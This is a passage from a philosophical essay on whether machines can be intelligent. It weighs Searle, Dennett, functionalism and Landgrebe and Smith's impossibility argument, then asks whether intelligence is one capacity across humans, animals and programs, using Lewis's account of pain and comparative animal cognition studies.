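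One difficulty is that most of what people want from an intelligent machine depends little on an observer. Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse. Someone has to decide that a certain voltage stands for "shelf ahead", and perhaps this makes the robot's computation relative to an observer. But nobody's interpretation can affect whether the robot hits the shelf. Similarly, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it, but that some things, such as sand, can never be food. Floridi was defending his account of information, and he agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think. Even so, his example shows that a property can depend on a relation between two things without depending on anyone's opinion.

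The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a more general reply. He argued that when we ascribe beliefs and desires to anything, including other people, we take what he called the *intentional stance*. We treat the thing as having certain beliefs and aims, and predict that it will do what is reasonable given them. Someone playing against a chess program cannot realistically predict its moves from its circuits, but can expect it to protect its queen. Dennett held that if this method predicts a thing's behavior reliably and no simpler method does as well, there is no further fact about whether the thing "really" has beliefs.

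Searle could say that Dennett still makes belief relative to an observer, since somebody has to take the stance. But the observer doesn't decide whether the stance yields accurate predictions. A player who treats a chess program as if it wants to lose its queen will keep predicting its moves badly.

Bennett and Hacker object to Dennett's claim that a part of the brain can "sort of" believe something, much as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. They reply that the child can answer questions and point to her father's office, while a part of a brain can do neither. In their view, a part of a brain sort of believes things only in the sense that a brain is sort of an ocean because it has brain waves. This is a good reply about parts of brains but a much weaker one about a program that answers questions, and Dennett needs the comparison with the child to hold for programs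 too.

Functionalism gives a reason to expect that something made of silicon could be intelligent in the way a person is. *Functionalists* hold that a state is a memory or a belief because of the job it does, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. Similarly, a clock is a clock because it keeps time, whether it uses a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain is like this, since an octopus can presumably be in pain although its nervous system is very unlike ours, and David Lewis later imagined a Martian whose pain had a hydraulic basis. If intelligence is also a matter of doing a certain job, then a machine made of any material that can do the job could be intelligent, though this doesn't show that any existing machine is.

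Searle knew this argument and drew the opposite conclusion. Programs run on many kinds of hardware because they consist only of formal rules, and in *Can Computers Think?* he says that this feature is "fatal" to the view that minds are programs, since having a mind takes more than following formal rules. He disagreed with the functionalists about what a mind has to do, but he accepted multiple realisation itself, as the artificial heart shows. Dennett, in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, describes Searle as crediting the brain with special causal powers quite distinct from the "control powers" that AI researchers study. Most of those researchers think a mind's job is control, which includes taking in information and guiding action, while Searle thinks the job includes producing consciousness.

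Searle often pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves everybody dry. A common response is that a simulation of someone doing long division still gets the right answer, and it is hard to see what it lacks as division. Intelligence is like long division if "intelligent" means able to solve problems and reach goals, but it could well be like a storm if the word implies consciousness. Kano, in *Can a Machine be Intelligent?*, argues that functionalists strip mental states of their subjective character when they describe them as functions, and that running those functions on a machine with no consciousness would not restore it. That may be right, but on this account the functions leave out experience, and nobody has shown that they also leave out abilities such as planning a journey.

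Searle therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence requires consciousness, and everyday examples don't provide a clear one. Someone who gives up on a crossword clue may think of the answer later, while washing up. She worked it out without being aware of doing so, and that work seems intelligent. Searle could reply that it happened in someone who is otherwise conscious. A participant in *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his argument unconvincing because it compares human thought with a spelling checker. The comparison may show that spelling checkers have no psychological states, but it doesn't show that no computer could have them.

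Bostrom defines superintelligence in terms of cognitive performance, and Searle concedes that machines can achieve much of this performance. Searle can object that "intellect" is the wrong word for a machine that outperforms everyone without being conscious, but this doesn't show that no such machine will exist. Hibbard thinks a machine's danger depends only on its behaviour, so he would not mind giving up the word.

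### Can anyone build a complex system?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence. Unlike Searle, they think machines will fail at things people can do. The book appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes at the start of a journal symposium on it.

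They take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. A living organism behaves intelligently when it meets a situation that is new both to it and to its species, and responds suddenly and appropriately, without trial and error. Their example is a foraging parrot that masters such a situation at the first attempt. The definition mentions only living organisms, so it excludes machines from the start. If Landgrebe and Smith stopped there, they would only have told us how they use the word. But they add an argument that doesn't depend on the definition:

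1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model of a complex system that predicts its behaviour well enough for engineering.
3. To engineer a machine that meets given requirements, one needs a model that predicts what the machine will do.
4. So nobody can engineer a machine with human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for systems with seven properties. A complex system can gain and lose elements over time, and its elements affect one another in different ways depending on what they are. Several physical forces act in it together. It has a supply of energy, so it doesn't settle into equilibrium. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts. It is chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later. It is also *non-ergodic*, which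 means roughly that one can't predict its path by averaging over all the states it could be in. The weather has these properties, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain does too. They call a computer a *logic system*, which has none of them.

Landgrebe and Smith have in mind a model that is "adequate and synoptic". Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, explains that such a model makes predictions accurate enough to rely on in the context for which someone needs it. According to Simon, Landgrebe and Smith argued in an earlier article that our brains are not computers. Their reasoning is that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, but if our brains were computers, we could do so only by modelling some of these systems adequately, which no computer can do.

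Simon thinks that "cope" has two meanings here. If it means doing as well as one would with an adequate model, then people don't cope, as stock market crashes show. If it means something less, such as boarding up the windows when the forecast is bad, then rough models are enough, and computers can have those. In their 2024 answers to critics, Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument is flawed but denied that it was the argument of their book.

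Simon's other objection does concern the book. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but people can build models that behave the way hurricanes in general do. Similarly, even if it is impossible to copy a particular person's brain, it may be possible to build something else with human-level intelligence. That system would have to be as capable as a person, but it isn't obvious that it would have to be as complex. Simon adds that computers can run processes with many of the seven properties, such as the Game of Life, in which simple rules for cells on a grid lead to patterns that are very hard to predict. Landgrebe and Smith answered that such programs only mimic some of a complex system's output, which doesn't create the system itself. This is a fair answer if the aim is to build a complex system, but output is most of what matters if the aim is to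 match what people can do.

Bill Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* argues that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that such AI may not need a perfect model of the mind. Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not assume a perfect model is needed. In their view, we can't model even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness, let alone our own. They also think the limit on our mathematics is permanent, because mathematics describes regularities and complex systems behave irregularly.

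Their premise about engineering looks like the weakest of the three. People bred sheepdogs for centuries without any model of how a dog's brain works. Landgrebe and Smith would say that breeders start with an animal that is already intelligent, and that no engineer can reproduce evolution. But the engineers who make large neural networks don't predict in detail what the networks will do either. They choose a design and a training method, train the network on a lot of data, and then test it to find out what it can do. Landgrebe has compared the design of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its designers tried one arrangement after another until something worked. He meant this as a criticism, but if people can make a working machine this way, they don't need a model that predicts its behavior in detail.

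### How their predictions have fared

In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that ChatGPT had certainly not changed anything, and that they did not expect anything else to do so. They also made claims about what such systems can't do, some of which now look wrong.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material, whereas general intelligence requires responding to new situations. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The new problems do resemble old ones, which Landgrebe and Smith could raise as an objection, but the teenagers who compete also prepare by working through old problems.

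By 2026 programmers were also giving whole tasks to *agents*, AI systems that act in many steps without waiting for instructions. An agent might run some code, read the error message and try something else. Scheler's definition of intelligence excludes this kind of trial and error. But it would also exclude a plumber who finds a leak by closing one valve after another, and it seems harsh to say that she isn't using her intelligence.

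Landgrebe and Smith also denied that chatbots based on language models can take part in conversations. They argued that after a few exchanges, a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the universe, so nobody could collect the data to train a model for it. But a program that has learned something general doesn't need to have seen every case. By the same reasoning, computers couldn't play Go, which also has far more possible games than there are stars, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that the program AlphaGo plays better than people.

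In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange messages for five minutes with another person and an AI system at the same time, and then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. So the prediction fails for a five-minute chat with a stranger. Landgrebe and Smith also said that chatbots can't sustain a conversation that meets demanding psychological needs, and five minutes is too short to test that.

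Some of their other examples remain untested, such as their claims that no machine will be able to look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. Plenty of programs can write a witty reply, but a speaker has only about a second to answer a heckler. Few parents would let their children take part in a playground test. These tasks require a body, or at least good timing, so success at mathematics is little evidence that a machine could do them. In the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, one contributor suggests that people tie general intelligence to a body because they think it requires receiving feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it, not because they think bodies are magical. An agent that reads error messages does some of this, but its surroundings are much more predictable than a playground.

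Landgrebe and Smith's main prediction, that no machine will ever cope with the human world about as well as people do, is still open. To refute it, a machine would have to succeed across the whole range of everyday problems, and even very strong results in mathematics and programming cover only part of that range. But they claimed to have shown that such a machine is impossible in principle, and the failure of several of their more specific claims is a reason to doubt this. They also complain that the writer Sam Harris treats machine superintelligence as inevitable without first asking what intelligence is. The complaint is fair, but asking that question does not guarantee a correct view of machines' limits.

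### Withholding a word or predicting a failure

Kano distinguishes two ways to argue about intelligent machines. One is to examine what the machines can do, and the other is to examine the concept of a machine and ask whether the concept of intelligence applies to it. In Kano's reading, Searle partly does the second. He doesn't discuss any particular computers. His conclusion follows from what he takes a computer and a mental state to be, so it covers every computer anyone will ever build.

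We can tell the two apart by asking what a machine would have to do to prove the author wrong. For Searle, nothing a machine did could prove him wrong. He wrote that if the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Bennett and Hacker similarly hold that a machine that gets every sum right still doesn't calculate. These authors refuse to apply the word "intelligent", or words close to it, to machines. One can argue with them about what the words mean or whether consciousness is necessary, but a machine can't refute them by performing well.

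Descartes, in a passage that Dennett quotes, allows that a machine could utter words, and could even cry out when someone touched it in a certain spot. But he predicts that it could never arrange its words to reply to the sense of whatever people said to it, as even the most stupid people can. Language models now do this routinely. Dennett, writing in 1988, thought Descartes had gone wrong because the machines he knew were clockwork. On Dennett's account, Descartes could see that ten thousand gears would never hold a conversation, but he could not take seriously the idea of a million gears spinning millions of times a second.

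Dennett says it is hard to tell a real proof that something is impossible from a failure of imagination. He says philosophers try to settle this with more argument, while AI researchers say, "Build it and see." Building the machine works very well as a reply to Descartes, but it is no use against Searle, who would agree that the machine does everything its builders promised and still deny that it is intelligent.

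Many authors combine a proposal about how to use words with a claim that can be tested. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that only living things are true agents, because only they produce and maintain their own bodies and so have goals of their own. In his view, a bacterium that swims towards food is acting for itself, while a program always acts for whoever gave it its task. He proposes replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". This is a proposal about words, so nothing a machine does could show it to be mistaken. But Jaeger also says that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous and ill-defined problems. People can test this by giving a program a vague request, such as "make this report less annoying", and seeing whether it does worse than a colleague would.

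Jaeger's claim that a language model will never set its own goals is harder to classify. It is a prediction if he means that a program will never adopt an aim that nobody gave it. But if he means that nothing a program does could count as setting its own goal, because people built the program, he is choosing not to describe programs that way, whatever they do.

Landgrebe and Smith mix the two as well. They say that AlphaGo is more capable at Go than human players but not more intelligent, because it can't find new solutions to problems it hasn't met. The claim about new solutions is a prediction. They also say that a machine can never have a will, and that nothing can seek power without one. This is a prediction if it means that no machine will ever try to gain control of things nobody gave it. But if a machine did try, they could still say that it had no will and so wasn't really seeking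 power.

When a prediction about machines fails, the person who made it may be tempted to deny that the result counts. Someone who said that no program would ever write a decent sonnet may say, when one does, that it isn't really a sonnet because no one felt anything. Changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable. A father may think that his daughter knows her letters because she can recite the alphabet, and then realise that she has only learned a song. His change of mind is reasonable because he can say what would show that he was wrong to doubt her, such as finding the "m" on a cereal packet.

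## Is intelligence the same capacity in humans, animals and machines?

Someone can accept that a program is intelligent and still doubt that it has what people have. The different-capacity claim is that "intelligence" refers to one capacity in people and another in programs, so a remarkably intelligent program need not have more of anything than a person does. Animals are a good test of this claim because biologists know how closely dogs, crows and people are related, and psychologists have given them similar problems for more than a century.

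### How things can share a word

Aristotle begins the *Categories* with two ways in which things can share a name. A man and an ox are both called "animal" in the same sense. But the Greek word for "animal", *zōon*, could also mean a figure in a painting, so an ox and a painted figure share the name in different senses. Philosophers now call a word *univocal* when it keeps its meaning from case to case and *equivocal* when it doesn't.

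Aristotle also noticed words that have different but related senses. One of his examples in the *Metaphysics* is "healthy", since a complexion is healthy only as a sign of health in a living body. Similarly, a question can't solve problems, but we seem to call it intelligent because an intelligent person would ask it. A program might be called intelligent only because its makers were, if they had worked out all its clever moves and written them down. That description fits AlphaGo poorly, because it plays Go better than the people who built it.

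"Intelligent" could mean the same thing for a crow and a dog even if nobody could say which has more intelligence. It would fail a test for equivocal words that Aristotle suggests in the *Topics*. He says that if a word means the same in two cases, either one has more of the quality or they have it equally. "Sharp" fails this test for a flavour and a musical note. But the test is too strict, because an adjective that covers several dimensions, such as "big" when applied to cities, can keep one meaning and still leave some pairs unranked.

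A passage in *On the Soul* is more useful for comparing species. Aristotle puts the capacities of living things in a series: plants feed and grow, animals also perceive, and humans also think. Each capacity depends on the ones before it, but it is less clear whether the earlier ones stay the same when a later one is added. Thought might leave perception as it is in other animals, or it might turn perception into something different, as baking does to flour.

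### Does reason change the rest of the mind?

Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, calls the bicycle view *additive*. An additive theorist first explains perception and desire without mentioning reason, then adds a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. Boyle prefers a *transformative* view, which is more like the cake.

Suppose a girl and a dog both see a sausage on a low table. The dog eats it, while the girl remembers that it belongs to her brother and leaves it. On the additive view, they may see and want the sausage in the same way, and the girl has something extra that holds her back. On the transformative view, even her seeing and wanting are different from the dog's. What she sees is already something she can give as a reason, and she can ask whether her hunger is a good reason to eat.

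Boyle thinks additive views face two problems, which resemble old problems for Descartes's division of mind from body. The first is explaining how reason could interact in the right way with capacities that are independent of it. If the girl's hunger only pushes her towards the table, her reason can presumably only push back. The second is explaining why she calls the hungry animal "I". If her reason oversees a creature that perceives and desires without it, "it" would seem the better word.

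In *Essentially Rational Animals*, Boyle concludes that rationality transforms all our principal mental powers and makes our minds different in kind from those of other animals. He reads Aristotle as agreeing with him and Descartes as disagreeing, though *Human Rationality* (2021) questions whether their texts support this reading.

If Boyle is right, a person's intelligence is not a dog's intelligence with more added. But he could still say that both are forms of intelligence, just as a sonnet and a limerick are both poems. The claim that they are different capacities also requires that the word "intelligence" names nothing general, and the transformative view doesn't establish that.

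*Transformative Theories of Rationality* argues against even the first step. It claims that if other animals don't perceive in precisely the sense we do, then they don't perceive at all. That is hard to believe of a dog that catches a ball in the air. According to the paper, transformative theories fail to separate two parts of the rational use of perception, one concerned with knowledge and the other with reflection. A dog might then know where the ball is in the same way its owner does, without being able to reflect on how it knows.

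Transformative views also make it hard to explain why different species are so alike. In *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students* (2007), Jessica Cantlon and Elizabeth Brannon showed rhesus monkeys and students two sets of dots, one after the other, then had them choose which of two further sets matched the total. The students chose correctly 94% of the time and the monkeys 76%. Both did worse when the two options were closer in number. An additive theorist can explain this easily, because both species would have the same rough sense of number. If reason has changed the students' perception throughout, it is surprising that their mistakes follow the same pattern as the monkeys'.

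Boyle could answer that the two species share a mechanism, and that the difference is in what a student can do with its results, such as defend her choice. This position is consistent, but it means that a performance test might find no difference between two capacities that differ in kind. The transformative view would then tell us little about who can solve which problems.

It is also uncertain whether only humans weigh reasons. In *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf and colleagues gave chimpanzees evidence that food was in one place and then evidence that it was in another. The chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence explicitly. Weighing evidence is a lesser ability than explaining why one weighed it as one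 did, but many transformative theorists would not expect it of an animal without language.

Language models are hard to fit into either view. They can produce and criticise reasons at length, but they have no hunger or eyesight that reason could regulate or transform. On the additive view, a model would be something like the motor without the bicycle.

### Lewis and the question of population

David Lewis's "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) offers a way for one word to apply to very different creatures. Lewis wanted to say that an imagined Martian and an imagined madman are both in pain. The Martian reacts to a pinch much as we do, but his pain consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet. The madman is human, but his pain has unusual causes and effects. It makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it.

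He therefore defined pain by its typical role in a population. In humans, injuries usually cause a certain brain state, and that state usually makes people wince. The madman is in pain when he is in that state, even though he doesn't wince. The Martian is in pain when he is in the state that has this role among Martians. As *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground* explains, "pain" then works as a description, which may pick out one physical property in humans and another in octopuses. "The national currency" similarly picks out the yen in Japan and the peso in Mexico without changing its meaning.

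Lewis wrote about pain, and this extension to intelligence is not his. Suppose that intelligence is whatever typically enables the members of a population to solve unfamiliar problems, learn from mistakes and choose means that suit their ends. In humans this would be some set of brain processes, and in a program some pattern of computation. "Intelligent" would then mean the same for both. The claim that intelligence is a different capacity in each would be true of the mechanisms but false of their function.

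But the account needs a population to which the machine belongs. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, lists four conditions that Lewis thought could make a population the appropriate one: it is ours, since "pain" is our word; the creature belongs to it; the creature is unexceptional in it; and it is a natural kind, such as a species. Humanity meets all four conditions for an ordinary human, but no population meets them all for a program.

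| Population | Is it ours? | Does the program belong to it? | Is the program typical of it? | Is it a natural kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Copies of the same program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| All computer programs | No | Yes | Perhaps not | No |

Whether a program counts as intelligent depends on the population it is compared with. In humans, brain activity fills the role that defines intelligence. A program has no brain, so it isn't intelligent by the human standard, no matter what problems it solves. It may well be intelligent by the standard of its own copies. On Schwitzgebel's reading, a population can set the standard for a creature if the creature belongs to it and it is a natural kind, because Lewis's view should allow that a mad Martian is in pain too. No population in the table both includes the program and is a natural kind.

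Schwitzgebel's main objection is that Lewis makes pain depend on facts outside the creature. The madman could end his pain by killing everyone who isn't mad, since he would then no longer be exceptional. The same objection applies to the extended account. If an unusual copy of a program counted as intelligent because of what its state does in the other copies, a company could take away its intelligence by deleting the others. A reader of the blog replied that a population can include its dead members. Schwitzgebel answered that pain would then depend on distant events that may have left no trace in anyone's brain.

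A further difficulty is that one member hardly affects what is typical of a large population. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott calculates that replacing one Los Angeles resident with someone two feet taller would raise the city's average height by about 150 nanometres. We can define a state that consists in humming for George and, for everyone else, in the brain state that is usually pain in humans. George makes almost no difference to the statistics, so this new state has the same typical role as the original brain state, and the statistics don't rule out saying that George is in pain whenever he hums. Elliott thinks this problem allows any coherent set of mental states to be assigned to anyone. He wants to refine Lewis's approach rather than give it up, perhaps by favouring natural states over ones patched together in this way.

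Whether someone is intelligent may not depend on the population they belong to. Lewis brought in populations to account for a madman who is in pain without any of the usual signs. That case is plausible, but it is much less plausible that someone could be highly intelligent if their brain had never enabled them to work anything out and never would. A paralysed woman who cannot answer questions is different, because her brain would still solve the problems if she had a way to reply. We can explain why she is intelligent by what goes on in her, without referring to other humans.

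Without reference to populations, we can define intelligence only by its function. This also helps with what Pober (2022) calls the "generality problem". Some theories identify human pain with one physical type, dog pain with another, and so on, which doesn't explain what makes them all pain. Similarly, a list of how people, crows and programs solve problems wouldn't explain why all of it is intelligence, but a shared function would, provided there is a single function rather than several. Experiments with animals are directly relevant to whether there is.

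### Is there a ladder of species?

People have long pictured animals on a ladder with humans at the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe a similar assumption in discussions of AI, that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They call this the *linear model*.

In *Scala Naturae* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticised psychologists for often treating fish, rats, cats and monkeys as steps on a ladder, each an earlier stage of the next. Species evolve in a branching tree, and all living species are at the tips, so rats are not the ancestors of cats, nor cats of monkeys. Goldfish and humans have had the same amount of time to evolve since their last common ancestor.

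This is a good argument against inferring the history of intelligence from a sequence of living animals, but it doesn't rule out ranking them by intelligence. Two cousins can differ in height although neither is descended from the other. In the same way, a monkey could be more intelligent than a goldfish.

The psychologist Euan Macphail looked for such differences in the experiments and thought they showed none, except between humans and other vertebrates. In a 1985 paper quoted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (2021), he wrote that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates", meaning non-human vertebrates. He defended this *null hypothesis* again in 1987. In his view, all these animals learn mainly by forming associations, which lets them detect what causes what, and every animal has to deal with causes wherever it lives. He thought humans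 do better because they have a special capacity for acquiring language.

This sounds very implausible, but Macphail pointed out that a difference in performance may not reflect a difference in intelligence. If rats learn a task faster than fish, the fish may be less intelligent, or they may have found it harder to see the lights used in the task, been less hungry, or cared less about the reward. Psychologists call these other factors *contextual variables*, and an experimenter has to rule them out before attributing a failure to lack of intelligence. In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, Macphail also found little convincing evidence that each species has learning mechanisms suited to its own way of life, which would prevent proper comparison between species from different habitats.

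The weakness of his argument is that failing to find differences doesn't show there are none, since small experiments with noisy results will miss many real ones. Later reviewers partly disagreed with him. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts that non-human vertebrates don't differ qualitatively but argues that they differ in degree. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) uses research on birds to argue that intelligence varies across species and that some intelligent behaviour depends on more than association.

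Macphail's view is additive in Boyle's sense, because he thinks humans have what other vertebrates have, plus language. If he were right, the different-capacity claim would be false for all non-human vertebrates, and comparing a pigeon with a chimpanzee would be easy.

In *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (2006), Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson combined published results on primates from nine kinds of laboratory problem, including using tools, reaching food by a detour, remembering where an object was, and learning that a previously wrong choice had become the right one. Some genera did better than others overall, with the great apes at the top, and they found no good evidence that any genus was especially good at one kind of problem. One would expect this pattern if primates differed in some general ability.

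This result is still about averages. Bigger animals tend to have longer legs, larger stomachs and stronger jaws, but these are separate traits. Primates that do well on many tasks might likewise have several separate abilities that evolved together. All nine kinds of problem also came from laboratories, so the study provides less evidence about skills that researchers seldom test, such as finding one's way through a forest.

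Birds complicate the ranking. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species of mammals and birds and found that species with larger brains did better. In one task, the animal had to reach food inside a transparent tube by going round to an open end instead of bumping into the front. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave this task to ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows, which did about as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains.

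### One test for apes and children

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Their paper, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, divides the tests into physical and social tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. In one, participants had to keep track of a reward after the experimenter moved the cups that hid it. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else was trying to do.

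On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68% correct, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74%, and the two ape species 33% to 36%. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on both sets of tasks. The researchers concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge.

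The children were only two years old, and human adults would beat chimpanzees at nearly all of these tasks. The comparison gives evidence of the order in which abilities develop, but little evidence of how far apart adult humans and adult chimpanzees are.

In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues used the results for the chimpanzees and children to examine which abilities go together. If chimpanzees who are good at one task also tend to be good at another, the two tasks may draw on a common ability. Both species had a distinct group of spatial abilities. The remaining abilities formed a single group in the chimpanzees, but separate physical and social groups in the children. This is close to a direct test of whether the two species share intelligence as a whole or only some parts of it, and the result favours parts. But the grouping can depend on which tasks are used and how reliable they are, so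 one study can't settle the question.

Within many species, any general ability that affects performance across different tasks seems weak at best. In *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks. The average was about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means the scores show no tendency to rise together and 1 means they rise together perfectly. Scores on different parts of human intelligence tests usually correlate considerably more strongly. Some of this gap may exist because animals are hard to score reliably, which lowers correlations, but the results give little support to the idea that all animals have a lesser amount of whatever human tests measure.

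Simone Pika and colleagues adapted the same battery for ravens and gave it to eight hand-raised birds at several ages. They reported in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Physical and Social Cognitive Skills* (2020) that the ravens did about as well as adult apes on quantities, causes and the social tasks, even at four months old, but had trouble with some of the spatial ones. The sample is small, but the similarity is striking because the last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived about 300 million years ago.

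### How a test can favour one species

The most famous case of an animal beating people at a mental task also shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) flashed five numerals on a touchscreen, then covered them with white squares that had to be touched in numerical order. Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, got about 80% right whether the numerals had been visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40% at 210.

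Ayumu had practised with numerals for years, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's level at the shortest exposure. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students in 2010, and both did better than he had. Ayumu's memory is impressive, but his results don't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people. These small studies show that people can match him with training, but not how many would or how long it would take them.

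An animal's body can also affect how well it does on an intelligence test. Gibbons once seemed poor at pulling in food on a string, a test that many primates pass. In 1967 Benjamin Beck noticed that their long, hook-like hands made it hard to pick up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings, the gibbons solved the problem.

The mirror test favours animals that rely on sight. A researcher puts a mark where the animal can see it only in a mirror, and watches whether it touches the mark on its own body. Elephants had failed the test with small mirrors, but when Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss (2006) gave three elephants a mirror big enough to show their whole bodies, one repeatedly touched the mark on her head. A dog may fail the test with a mirror of any size but still be able to tell its own scent from another dog's.

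Herrmann's battery raises similar worries. Human experimenters ran all the social tasks, so the children were dealing with their own species and the apes with another. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave the battery to apes raised in close, constant communication with people. These apes did better than apes raised in the usual laboratory or zoo conditions, especially at communication, and their results were very similar to the two-year-olds'. Upbringing may therefore explain part of the gap that Herrmann's team found. The species still differ, because human children grow up among humans without any special programme.

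*Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023) lists common limits of animal tests. The animal may have no interest in the task, or may be following its own plan. Experiments with crows have shown that small changes in a task can alter how well animals do. Testers can also overestimate an animal's abilities. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early twentieth century, was reading tiny movements in the people who questioned him.

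Octopuses combine several of these problems. Hoffmann describes them as rather slow learners in the laboratory, where they can manage simple mazes and unscrew jars. In one well-known experiment, only octopuses that had opened containers before could get food out of a bottle. Yet some captive octopuses seem to have learned within minutes to put out the bright lights over their tanks by squirting water at them. Hoffmann suspects that the formal tests didn't give them enough reason to try.

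These design failures make it hard to know whether a score measures the same ability in two species, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. They are a better argument for careful testing than for the different-capacity claim. Beck's gibbons failed for a reason unrelated to intelligence, and once he raised the string, they did what other primates do. That would be odd if their intelligence were an entirely different capacity.

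### Six symptoms of intelligence

The psychologist Howard Gardner is known for the theory that people have several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and spatial ones. He originally proposed seven and later added an eighth. Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024), in *Who Owns Intelligence?*, ask how one might judge animals, plants and machines together. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who had proposed "symptoms of the aesthetic". A thing with most of these symptoms counted as art, and a thing with few or none did not. Gardner and his coauthors propose six symptoms of intelligence:

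1. solving, or trying to solve, a problem that the species may face
2. making something that may benefit the individual, the group or the species
3. communicating information that matters for survival or thriving
4. improving through practice, teaching or feedback
5. training other members of the species
6. showing awareness or consciousness

For each symptom, a judge decides that the candidate shows it easily, possibly shows it or fails to show it, or that they can't tell. Gardner and colleagues use "species" to include computer systems. They conclude that many animals deserve to be called intelligent, that whole species of plants reasonably can be, and that refusing to call computer systems intelligent now looks "indefensible (if not perverse)". They are more careful about consciousness, because a program can easily claim to be conscious when it isn't.

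The proposal has two advantages. It doesn't rule out any kind of thing in advance, and it requires anyone who denies that something is intelligent to say which symptom is missing. For example, someone who denies that a goldenrod is intelligent has to account for the chemicals it releases when beetles attack, which prompt neighbouring plants to prepare their own defences.

But a list of symptoms can't show that everything on it belongs to one capacity. Two candidates could each have half the symptoms on the list and share none of them. Fever and a cough can both be symptoms of flu because the same virus causes both. Gardner and colleagues don't say what common cause would link the symptoms on the list, and Gardner may well think there isn't one, since he believes in separate intelligences.

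The six symptoms are also of little use for measuring how much intelligence something has. The three authors considered judging whether one member of a species is consistently better than another, but decided against it for now. They would be willing to say that apes are more intelligent than baboons on some criterion, but not that one dog is more intelligent than another, because researchers can rarely control the surroundings where each dog grew up. This worry is reasonable, but it seems to apply even more strongly to apes and baboons, whose surroundings differ at least as much.

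Gardner and colleagues assess machines against his list of intelligences and find uneven results. They rate language models very highly for language and logic, and find signs of musical, spatial, bodily and naturalist intelligence in suitable systems. They are cautious about how well machines deal with people, and suspect that speaking of a program's understanding of itself may be a category mistake. Their claim that chimpanzees have better short-term memory for numbers than humans needs to be corrected for the effect of practice.

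### Shared parts or a shared whole?

There is good evidence that humans and other primates share some components of intelligence. Monkeys and students make the same pattern of errors when they add dots, which is stronger evidence than equal scores would be. Chimpanzees and small children do equally well at many problems about objects. Because these species are closely related, the simplest explanation is that they inherited some of the same abilities from a common ancestor.

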